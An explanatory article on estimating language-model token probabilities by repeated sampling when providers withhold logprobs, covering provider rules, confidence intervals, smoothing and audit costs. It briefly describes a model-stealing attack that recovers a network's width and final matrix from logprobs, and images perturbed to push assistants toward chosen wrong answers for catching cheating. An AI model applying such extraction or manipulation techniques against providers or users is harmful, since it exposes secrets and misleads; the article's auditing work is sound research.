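# Auditing language models by sampling when token probabilities are hidden

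## Token probabilities and which interfaces return them

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before adding each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers who audit language models, testing their behavior from outside, have built many of their tests on these probabilities. But most of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers. Auditors reach them through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts a text over the internet and returns the model's reply, and the owner decides whether it also returns the probabilities. OpenAI, Google and xAI returned them for some earlier models but don't for several recent ones. Auditors can still estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

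### How a model draws a token

The network inside a language model takes the text so far and assigns a score, z_i, to each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each probability is therefore conditional on the text before it. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) counts both the user's words and whatever the model has already written as part of that text. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the text before that token.

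T in the formula is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, a lower one sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

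Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.8, the toy model keeps its first two tokens, now at 0.67 and 0.33, and the third can never appear. OpenAI allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and top-p values from 0 to 1 in one of its text interfaces, and the reference page, *Create chat completion*, advises against changing both. Anyone who counts answers measures the distribution after these settings have altered it.

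Interfaces report a probability as a logprob, its natural logarithm. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has a logprob of −4.61. Raising e to the logprob gives the probability. Logarithms are convenient because the logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the whole sequence. An interface may return only the logprob of the sampled token, or it may also return the top-k logprobs, those of the k most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI sets the maximum k at 20 and warns that its interface may return fewer tokens than requested.

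According to the same reference page, the interface returns logprobs only for tokens in the model's own output. A developer cannot submit an existing text and get the probability of each of its tokens. Many tests for training data need those probabilities, so even an interface that returns logprobs may not be enough for them.

A token probability measures how likely a model is to write a word, which can differ greatly from the odds of the event the word describes. Toney-Wails and Wails asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin, roll a die and make eight other chance selections, each five times in plain wording and five times with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The replies were all valid outcomes, counting a few partial ones such as a roulette number without its colour, but the probabilities were nowhere near the odds. GPT-4.1 gave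 "heads" a probability of 1.0, and still 0.999 when the prompt specified a fair coin. On the die, it gave a four a probability of 0.96. The test was small, with ten prompts and two models, but the coin result alone is enough to show the difference. An auditor has to test separately whether a token probability also tracks the chance that the word is true.

### Levels of access

Auditors classify their methods by the access they require. Some methods need the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, or its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Some authors call any access without weights or activations "black-box", whether or not it includes logprobs. Others reserve the term for access that returns only text, and call access with logprobs "grey-box". A method that "works in the black-box setting" may therefore run on any commercial model, or it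 may need logprobs, which many current models don't return. The wider sense is more useful, as long as access to generated text without probabilities has its own name, "text-only access".

### What one probability adds to one answer

Suppose an auditor asks a model two yes/no questions, one about the length of a famous river and one about a rare drug interaction, and the model answers "yes" to both. The two answers look the same from the text alone. But if the interface also returns the probability distribution at the position of the answer, the auditor might see that "yes" had a probability of 0.97 for the river and 0.55 for the drug, with "no" taking the rest. The auditor can then tell from a single reply that the drug answer was close to a coin toss, and that the model might well have answered "no" on another call.

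The difference matters most when the model's behavior changes. If the provider swaps in another model and the probability of "yes" on the river question drops from 0.97 to 0.85, someone who reads only one reply will probably not notice, because most replies will still be "yes". Someone who can see the logprob will notice the drop immediately.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, chose models that return token probabilities. To measure how strongly a pre-filled value in a prompt shifts a model's choice toward that value in two economic games, they compared the value's probability with and without the pre-fill. Logprobs let them estimate the distribution of choices from one pass through the model. They note that with text alone, they would have needed many noisy repeated draws for each condition.

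Four kinds of audit rely on token probabilities. An auditor can predict a model's errors by asking it follow-up questions and feeding the probabilities of its replies to a classifier, a small program that learns to separate wrong answers from right ones. The auditor can detect training data, which is called membership inference, by checking whether the model gives a text higher probabilities than it gives comparable texts it was not trained on. The auditor can check a model's identity by comparing the probabilities an interface returns with those of the model the provider claims to serve. Finally, the auditor can measure confidence by treating the probability of an answer as a score and testing whether answers at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

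Ordinary developers also use logprobs as a confidence score. One developer's product answered questions from retrieved documents and used logprobs to indicate how far to trust each answer. After moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove the request for logprobs and opened the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's developer forum.

### What the main providers return in late 2026

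OpenAI's current rule depends on whether a model uses hidden reasoning, which is text generated before the visible answer that the interface withholds or only summarises. Developers control the amount with a setting called reasoning effort, whose lowest value is "none". In *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers moving to its newest models, OpenAI tells them to remove temperature, top-p and all requests for logprobs whenever the effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none". OpenAI does not say so, but it follows that neither model returns logprobs or lets the auditor choose a temperature at any setting.

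GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept a reasoning effort of "none". The rule in the migration guide implies that they can return logprobs at that setting, but an implication is weak evidence for an audit, and one test call would settle the question. Any logprobs returned would describe the model only with its reasoning switched off. The audit would not measure the different process that produces answers for customers who run GPT-6 Luna at a higher effort.

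OpenAI's original GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," which a user quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* Logprobs returned with GPT-5.1 at effort "none", without an announcement according to the same user. One participant in the thread found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of the drawn token. GPT-5.1 could also return the five most likely tokens, but the other three failed with a server error when asked for two or more. Later GPT-5.4 returned twenty, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. However, Montero-Porras and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano with top-5 lists, so the errors look more like intermittent faults than a policy, though they could still disrupt an audit that has to be repeated.

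OpenAI's older models without hidden reasoning return token probabilities more reliably. Toney-Wails and Wails got the full twenty token probabilities from GPT-4.1. But OpenAI lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and the main version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Anthropic restricts the sampling settings without any such exception. On Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error. (Top-k here limits the draw to the k most likely tokens and is unrelated to a list of logprobs.) Opus 5 also generates hidden reasoning by default. The reasoning text comes back empty unless the developer asks for a summary, but Anthropic bills the reasoning as output either way. Developers can turn reasoning off only at the effort level "high" or below. Montero-Porras and colleagues left Claude out of their study because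 they could not get logprobs from it. An auditor of Opus 5 therefore has text-only access at one fixed temperature, and pays for reasoning tokens on every repeated question unless she turns reasoning off.

Google introduced logprobs late and then withdrew them for newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and promoted them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. A user in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been requesting top-5 lists from the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the interface began rejecting the requests overnight. J_Kvt later asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision. According to the reply, the system was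 working as intended and Google no longer returns logprobs for 3.X models.

J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a participant in the earlier thread had reported losing them on Gemini 2.5 as well, so an auditor should check before starting. Availability also depends on the endpoint, and a model that returns no logprobs at one of Google's endpoints may still return them at another. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer found no logprob settings in Google's newer Interactions interface, although the older one had them. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

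xAI's rule is the easiest to miss. According to xAI's *Inference API*, Grok 4.20 and newer models do not support logprobs, and the service silently ignores the request for them. An audit script written for an older Grok will run to the end without an error message, and its author discovers the gap only on looking for the numbers.

DeepSeek offered probabilities for the twenty most likely tokens in 2025, when Toney-Wails and Wails ran their experiment. At least some companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still return token probabilities. Montero-Porras and colleagues obtained lists of the five most likely tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many hosts in a common format. An auditor can also run such a model on her own hardware and read the entire distribution. This shows how the model behaves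 with the downloaded weights, but not whether a particular host serves those weights unaltered.

Interfaces and their rules, October 2026:

| Provider and models | Logprobs | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None (inferred from the rule) | No effort "none"; no choice of temperature or top-p | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Implied at effort "none" only | Temperature and top-p under the same rule | OpenAI |
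| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes, at effort "none" | Longer lists sometimes fail | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*; Montero-Porras and colleagues |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 | Top 20 (observed 2025) | No hidden reasoning | Toney-Wails and Wails |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 | None | Default temperature, top-p and top-k only; Opus 5 reasons by default | Anthropic; Montero-Porras and colleagues |
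| Google: Gemini 3.X | None | Previews returned them for a time | J_Kvt |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by a user's report | Depends on the endpoint | J_Kvt |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 and newer | None | The service ignores the request without an error | xAI |
| DeepSeek: DeepSeek-Chat | Top 20 (observed 2025) | Later changes possible | Toney-Wails and Wails |
| Hosted Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 9B | Top 5 (observed 2026) | Varies by host | Montero-Porras and colleagues |

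Some rows have better evidence than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI document the restrictions on their newest models themselves. The evidence for Google is a forum reply, and for DeepSeek and the open-weight hosts it is the experience of researchers who used them. The overall pattern is still clear, and it limits which models researchers can study. Montero-Porras and colleagues concede that their seven models are not a representative sample of the frontier because the availability of logprobs depends on the provider. The same limitation applies to any new study that needs logprobs.

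### Why providers withhold them

The providers have said little about why they restrict token probabilities. OpenAI's guide and xAI's reference entry state the restriction without giving a reason, and the forum reply about Gemini confirms only that the change was deliberate. All other explanations are outsiders' inferences, some of them well founded.

The best-supported inference is that logprobs leak trade secrets. Two 2024 papers argued this, one by Finlayson and colleagues and the other, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini and colleagues. In its last step, a model multiplies an internal vector of d numbers by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d, but every score vector the model can produce lies in a space of only d dimensions. Someone who collects enough of these vectors can therefore find d by counting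 how many are linearly independent. This number is the width of the network, which companies often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the last matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates, for two older OpenAI models. An interface that returns only a short list of logprobs does not return complete vectors, but attackers could reconstruct them by biasing the model towards chosen tokens.

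This gives a company a motive to withhold logprobs, but it probably isn't the full explanation. Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI more than a year after the two papers, and OpenAI was still returning top-20 lists for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A provider worried only about this attack could also have restricted token biases and kept returning logprobs.

Providers probably also withhold token probabilities to make their models harder to copy. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A plain-text reply contains only one token per position, while a top-20 list also includes the alternatives and their probabilities, so each paid request provides more training information. The same motive would also explain hidden reasoning text, though no provider in the table has given it as the reason for dropping logprobs.

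A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* offers a more mundane theory, without evidence. The participant says OpenAI was already running a separate calculation to produce sanitised logprobs, which hid special tokens and masked the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20, and that it probably dropped the feature when the reasoning models arrived.

There may also be a technical reason. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the answer's first visible token is conditional on reasoning that the customer cannot see, and it may be close to 1 even if the model was uncertain earlier. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched reasoning off in the GPT models because it would have altered the logprobs. OpenAI's rule fits this explanation better than secrecy, since a model's last matrix is the same at every effort setting and logprobs would reveal just as much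 about it at "none".

### What a partial list leaves out

Interfaces that return logprobs rarely return them for the whole next-token distribution. If the probabilities in a top-5 list add up to c, the remaining 1 − c belongs to tokens the auditor cannot see. She knows only that each of these tokens has a probability no higher than the lowest on the list and no higher than 1 − c. If the five add up to 0.93 and the lowest is 0.04, a missing token's probability could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.04.

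Montero-Porras and colleagues dealt with this by setting a threshold. In the main version of their games, a model picks a whole number from 0 to 30, such as how many units to take from a resource it shares with three other players. For each combination of model, game and prompt, they added up the probabilities of the valid answers in the top-5 list and called the sum coverage. They flagged cases with coverage below 0.90 as partially observed and excluded them from every analysis that needed the full distribution, without filling in the missing values.

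The rule is cautious, but it excludes the cases in which a model is least decided. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one number passes easily, while one that spreads it evenly over all 31 would have a coverage of 16%. The authors suggest that a pre-filled value can shift the answer more in these undecided cases, where no single number stands out. In one comparison for GPT-5.4 nano, exclusions for low coverage, failed calls or a missing baseline left only two of five pre-filled values to average over.

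More probabilities are missing when an answer is longer than one token. Some models write 23 as "2" followed by "3", and for these Montero-Porras and colleagues multiplied the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2". They counted "2" as the answer 2 only if the model then stopped, because otherwise the probability of 2 would have included those of 20 to 29. Toney-Wails and Wails point out that an interface lists alternatives at each position only for the tokens the model has already generated. If the reply was 23, the list at the second position shows what might have followed "2" but not the chance of an "8" after "1", so the probability of 18 remains unknown. To get it, the auditor has to supply the "1" and make the model continue from there. Not every host permits this, and Montero-Porras and colleagues dropped a larger Qwen model because its provider limited the technique.

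These gaps also affect summary measures such as entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy equals −Σ p_i log₂ p_i and is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Toney-Wails and Wails computed entropy from top-20 lists and assigned all the missing probability to a single extra token labelled "other". They note that this probably makes their figures slight underestimates. The size of the error depends on what "other" contains. If it holds 5% of the probability, spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the calculation underestimates entropy by about half a bit.

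The entropy calculated from twenty tokens and one "other" also cannot exceed log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, at a single position. A perfectly random choice has a higher entropy than that in seven of the ten scenarios that Toney-Wails and Wails used, including drawing a playing card (5.7 bits) and naming a month and day (8.5 bits). In those scenarios, even a model that chose perfectly at random, with one token for each outcome, would have appeared to fall short. Their main finding still holds, because the outcomes of a coin flip or die roll fit within twenty tokens and the models failed there too. GPT-4.1's coin flip had an entropy of 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

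## Estimating a probability by counting repeated answers

An auditor who gets no probabilities from an interface can send the same question many times and count the replies. If 43 of 50 replies are "yes", she estimates the probability of "yes" at 0.86. This share is the sampled frequency. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the model version and every setting, and record them.
2. Send the prompt k times in separate requests.
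3. Assign each reply to one category from a list made in advance.
4. Count the replies in each category and divide by k.
5. Report the frequency together with k and an interval for the true probability.

The requests have to be separate because earlier answers in a conversation become part of the text the model continues, and so influence later answers. The formulas below assume that the k draws are independent and that the model stays the same throughout. If either assumption fails, more draws will not correct the error.

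### Sorting replies into categories

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, used this procedure to catch students who copy homework answers from AI assistants. They made small changes to the images in multiple-choice questions, designed to push an assistant towards one particular wrong answer without affecting human students. A student who gives many of these wrong answers has probably copied them. To judge the strength of that evidence, the researchers needed to know how often each assistant gives the intended wrong answer to each question, so they sent it every selected question 30 times.

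The team's prompt asked for only the capital letter of the correct option, and they reduced each reply to that letter. A strict prompt makes replies easier to sort, but models don't always follow it. Of the six open-weight models the team used to design the images, four always answered in the required format, while Gemma-4-E4B did so only 88% of the time.

One answer can also have several spellings, such as "Yes", "yes" and "Yes.", and a model may have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space. An auditor working from logprobs has to find all these tokens and add up their probabilities, as Braun and colleagues do in their formula for interfaces that return logprobs. Counting text is simpler because the auditor only has to ignore spaces, punctuation and capitalization when comparing replies. Answers several tokens long are also easier to handle by counting, because a reply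 of "23" counts as 23 however the model split it. But the auditor must let the reply finish. If she caps the output at one token to save money, a model that writes "2" and then "3" will appear to have answered 2.

An auditor should count refusals as a separate category. They are easy to find on Claude Opus 5 because a refused request returns the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic also offers an optional setting that automatically sends refused requests to another model. The auditor should leave it off, or some of the answers she counts will come from that model.

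A reply can also run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, for example, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B the same maths problem several times. One reply reached the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, another reached a wrong answer after 3,032, and a third was still calculating at the 4,096-token limit. They treat unfinished replies as a separate outcome. If an auditor drops them, she keeps only the replies short enough to finish, so the token limit affects which replies she counts.

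The auditor then has to decide which probability to estimate. Suppose 100 replies contain 60 "yes", 20 "no", 15 refusals and 5 that fit no category. The estimate of P(yes) is 0.60. The estimate of P(yes given yes or no) is 60/80, or 0.75, and it rests on 80 draws instead of 100. This conditional estimate is the right one for replacing a feature originally computed by rescaling the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1. P(yes) is better for detecting a change in the model. If refusals rise from 15 to 55 and the other replies keep their proportions, P(yes) falls by about half while the conditional probability stays at 0.75. Publishing all four counts is safest, since readers can compute either figure from them.

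### The standard error

Let X be 1 if a draw gives the answer of interest and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, the true probability. Since X² = X, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the total count has a variance of kp(1 − p). The frequency is the count divided by k, which divides the variance by k² and leaves p(1 − p)/k. The standard error is the square root:

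SE = √( p(1 − p) / k )

| True probability | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many draws. At k = 10, an answer with a probability of 0.5 will often have a frequency of 0.3 or 0.7. The standard error is smaller for an answer with a probability of 0.01, but at k = 100 it is still about as large as the probability.

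Because of these errors, a small change takes many samples to detect. In the earlier river example, a single logprob was enough to show a drop from 0.97 to 0.85. An auditor who counts answers needs roughly 90 draws before the change of model and 90 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Intervals

The textbook 95% interval is the observed frequency p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p̂ because the true probability p is unknown. This interval fails badly in the cases that auditors meet most often. If all ten replies are "yes", the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 1, even though ten draws can't rule out that the model sometimes says "no".

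In simulations with 100 observations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the textbook 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They studied a model's accuracy on a small benchmark, but the same formula applies to a count of "yes" replies. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already called the interval's behaviour chaotic and said that the common textbook rules for when it is safe cannot be trusted.

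The Wilson interval fixes most of this. It contains every value of p for which the observed frequency would lie within z standard errors, computing the standard error from that p instead of from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

( p̂ + z²/2k ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/k )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The interval never collapses to a point and never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

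The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the counts. Its lower end is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which a count at least as low would have only a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. This guarantee makes it somewhat wider, and Bowyer and colleagues call it too conservative for everyday use.

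Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound for the average of any k independent numbers between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − η, the true mean lies within √( ln(2/η) / (2k) ) of the observed mean. The bound ignores the fact that counts are made up only of zeros and ones, so for counts it is much wider than necessary.

95% intervals for three results:

| Method | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
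|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.714 to 1.086 | 1 to 1 | 0.841 to 0.959 |
| Wilson | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.722 to 1 | 0.826 to 0.945 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.555 to 0.997 | 0.692 to 1 | 0.824 to 0.951 |
| Hoeffding | 0.471 to 1 | 0.571 to 1 | 0.764 to 1 |

For a routine report, the Wilson interval is the best default. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all values of p as equally likely, and Brown and colleagues also recommend Wilson for small samples. Clopper-Pearson is preferable if the bound will be used to accuse someone, because its coverage never falls below the stated level. Hoeffding is useful when the data are not counts.

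Braun and colleagues used the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson bounds for different kinds of data. Where an interface returns usable logprobs, their method averages the reported probability of the answer over repeated calls and subtracts a Hoeffding margin. The reported probabilities are fractions such as 0.93, so a formula for counts would not apply. The method switches to counts and a Clopper-Pearson bound if the interface returns no probabilities, rescales those on a short list to add up to 1, or uses sampling settings that make the reported probabilities differ from how often the model actually gives each answer. Because the providers differed so much, Braun and colleagues used counts for every assistant in their main results.

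The audit needed only a lower bound, so it put the whole 5% error on one side. If all 30 replies give the target answer, the bound is the value of p for which p³⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.905. The audit used 30 calls because this is enough to put the bound above 0.9. If 28 of the 30 replies give the target answer, the bound still exceeds 0.80, but a bound of 0.95 requires 60 out of 60, and a bound of 0.99 requires about 300 out of 300. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a weaker bound even with logprobs, only 0.777 if all 30 calls had returned a probability of 1.

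Each of these intervals covers one question, so an auditor who computes twenty should expect about one to miss the true probability. To be 95% sure that all twenty hold, she can allow each a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. Thirty hits out of thirty then give a lower bound of 0.819 instead of 0.905. Braun and colleagues describe this correction but use the single-question bound in their main results.

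They also made fresh calls for the final estimates instead of reusing the ones that selected the questions, because a question can be selected on a lucky count. If a model says "yes" with a probability of 0.8 on each of 1,000 questions, about 107 of them will show ten "yes" replies out of ten. An auditor who keeps only those questions and reuses their counts will wrongly believe that the model is nearly certain of all 107 answers.

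### Rare answers

Counting works worst for answers the model rarely gives. If an answer has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in k draws is (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01 and k = 100, an auditor has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of recording a frequency of zero.

A count of zero in k draws still gives an upper bound on p. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which is close to 3/k unless k is very small. Zero hits in 100 draws therefore put p below about 3%, but the auditor cannot tell whether p is 2% or one in a billion, which a logprob would have shown.

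A useful estimate of a rare answer needs a standard error that is small compared with p. The ratio of the two is √( (1 − p)/(kp) ). Setting it to 10% and solving for k gives k = 100(1 − p)/p:

- 100 draws for p = 0.5
- 9,900 draws for p = 0.01
- 99,900 draws for p = 0.001

Long answers are almost always rare in this sense, because their probability is a product of many factors below 1. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examines how likely a model is to continue a passage from its training data almost word for word. Sampling would mean giving the model the opening of the passage many times and counting the continuations that are close enough, for example those within five single-character or single-token edits of the original. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation, partly because the samples may not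 include a close match even when such matches have a fairly high combined probability.

### Logarithms and smoothing

Rare answers cause even more trouble in the many tests that add up log-probabilities over the words of a text. A word that never appears among the draws gets an estimated probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such word makes the score of the entire text infinite.

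Even when the count is above zero, the logarithm of the frequency is too low on average. To see why, expand it around the true value:

ln p̂ ≈ ln p + (p̂ − p)/p − (p̂ − p)²/(2p²)

The middle term averages to zero because the average of p̂ is p. The average of (p̂ − p)² is the variance, p(1 − p)/k, so the last term averages to −(1 − p)/(2kp). This is negative because the logarithm is steeper below p than above it, so an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

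For p = 0.5 and k = 10, the bias is −0.05. For p = 0.01, k must be 1,000 for the bias to be that small. This is much smaller than the random error in a single log-probability at that setting, which is about 0.31. But when a test adds up the log-probabilities of hundreds of words, the random errors partly cancel while the biases accumulate, so a sum over 200 such words would be about 10 too low. The formula also breaks down when the expected count, kp, is near 1 or below, because many of the counts are then zero.

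The usual remedy is additive smoothing, which adds a small number a to the count of every category before dividing. With m categories and S hits in k draws, the estimate is (S + a)/(k + ma). For a yes/no question with a = 1, this is (S + 1)/(k + 2), which is also the mean of the posterior distribution that Bowyer and colleagues use for their intervals. Zero hits in 100 draws then give an estimate of 1/102, or about 0.0098, whose natural logarithm is about −4.6.

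Smoothing removes the infinity, but the new estimate depends mainly on the choice of a. If the true probability is 0.001, the smoothed estimate is ten times too high. Two answers with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 will almost always get the same estimate. Smoothing also distorts the estimates when there are many categories. If an auditor adds 1 to the count of each of 100,000 tokens, a token that came up in all 100 draws gets an estimated probability of about 0.001.

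A smaller value of a works better for logarithms. Adding ½ to the count raises the logarithm by about 1/(2kp), which cancels nearly all of the bias for a rare answer if the expected count is around ten or more. For smaller expected counts, no value of a is reliable.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a related formula to test whether a text was in a model's training data. It estimates each word's probability from repeated draws, adds a small constant ε, and takes the logarithm of the sum. The constant sets a floor for words that never appear, and the smaller it is, the more a single appearance changes the score. With 100 draws and ε = 0.000001, one appearance raises a word's score from −13.8 to −4.6. With ε = 0.01, the score rises only from −4.6 to −3.9. The paper notes that exact matches are sparse on a limited budget, and also smooths the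 estimates by giving credit for similar words.

### What an audit costs

An audit that asks 50 follow-up questions after each of 1,000 answers needs 50,000 calls with logprobs, or 500,000 if it samples each question ten times.

Suppose each call contains 300 input tokens. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. The input for 500,000 calls comes to 150 million tokens and costs $750. If each reply is a single token, the output costs another $12.50. If the model also generates 200 tokens of hidden reasoning before each answer, the output comes to 100.5 million tokens and costs $2,512.50 instead.

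| Draws per question | Calls | One output token | 200 reasoning tokens and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $76.25 | $326.25 |
| 10 | 500,000 | $762.50 | $3,262.50 |
| 100 | 5,000,000 | $7,625 | $32,625 |

The top row shows what the audit would cost if one call per question were enough. This is hypothetical for Opus 5, which returns no logprobs. Most research groups can afford ten draws per question, but the standard error on each question is then as high as 0.16. A hundred draws with reasoning would cost as much as a small research grant. Measuring a single probability of 0.001 to within 10% would cost about $150 even without reasoning.

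The number of draws an audit needs depends on how it uses the estimated probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, which requires only a rough ranking of next-token probabilities over a very large number of text passages. The paper tries the counting method on OLMo-7B, an open model whose real probabilities can be looked up. It gives the model a 16-token prefix from each of three million training-data samples and counts how often the model produces the token that came next in the original. The correlation between these counts and the real probabilities was 0.71 with one draw per prefix, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. An audit like this gains more from spending its budget on extra passages than on extra draws per passage, but an audit of one particular answer can't add passages.

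Some interfaces can return several completions for one request. OpenAI's n parameter does this, and OpenAI says it bills for the generated tokens of all the completions, which implies that it charges for the prompt only once. At the prices above, ten completions per request would reduce the $762.50 bill to $87.50. With reasoning, the bill would still be $2,587.50, because most of it is for output. Like logprobs, this saving is becoming unavailable, since OpenAI's newer models reject any request that sets n, even to 1.

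Prompt caching lowers the price of the start of a prompt if the provider has recently processed the same text. It suits repeated draws, which all use the same prompt, but only if the prompt is long enough. The minimum on Opus 5 is 512 tokens, so a 300-token prompt doesn't qualify. When the items are long documents, the auditor should put the document first and the question last, so that all 50 questions about an item share the same opening.

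Opus 5 also supports batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits longer for the results. Providers usually give a discount for this. At half price, for example, the 500,000 calls would cost $381.25 without reasoning and $1,631.25 with it. Each request in a batch remains separate, so the draws stay independent. Putting several questions into one prompt saves input tokens, but each answer then depends on the questions and answers before it, so the auditor measures a different probability.

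### Stopping early

An auditor can save money by asking a question five times, then asking it five more times only if the replies differ. If one answer has a probability of 0.97, the first five replies agree 86% of the time, and she makes 5.7 calls on average instead of 10. If two answers are equally likely, she makes 9.7 calls on average, so the extra calls go mostly to uncertain questions, where more draws are useful.

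However, the stopping rule affects the estimate. At a true probability of 0.97, the frequency under this rule averages 0.983, because five early agreements end the sampling and count as 1.0, with no later draws to correct them. Other rules can bias the estimate much more. If a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and the auditor samples until the first "yes", the frequency averages 0.69. The ordinary intervals also lose their guarantee if an auditor keeps checking them and stops when she likes the result. Braun and colleagues recommend either fixing the batches in advance and dividing the allowed error among them, or using an interval that remains valid however often the auditor checks it.

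Most work on early stopping aims to get a better answer from the model by majority vote, rather than to estimate an answer's probability. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running probability for each candidate answer and stops sampling once one of them is high enough. On five reasoning benchmarks, this reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote. However, stopping as soon as the winner is clear gives little information about how often that answer would have come up.

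*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for the narrower question of whether a particular answer is the model's most common one. The auditor names the answer before she starts and chooses an error rate ε. She can then stop whenever the test allows it, and the chance of wrongly certifying the answer as the most common is at most ε. She does not need a complete list of possible answers.

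The test resembles a series of bets. Start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1 + λ whenever the named answer appears and by 1 − λ whenever its closest rival does, and ignore all other replies. If the named answer is no more likely than a given rival, the stake against that rival does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Ota and colleagues require it to reach 3/ε, which is 60 for an error rate of 5%. With λ = 0.5, 14 replies for the named answer and 2 for the rival bring it to 73, which is enough. (The actual method averages over several values of λ, because the best one depends on the unknown probabilities.)

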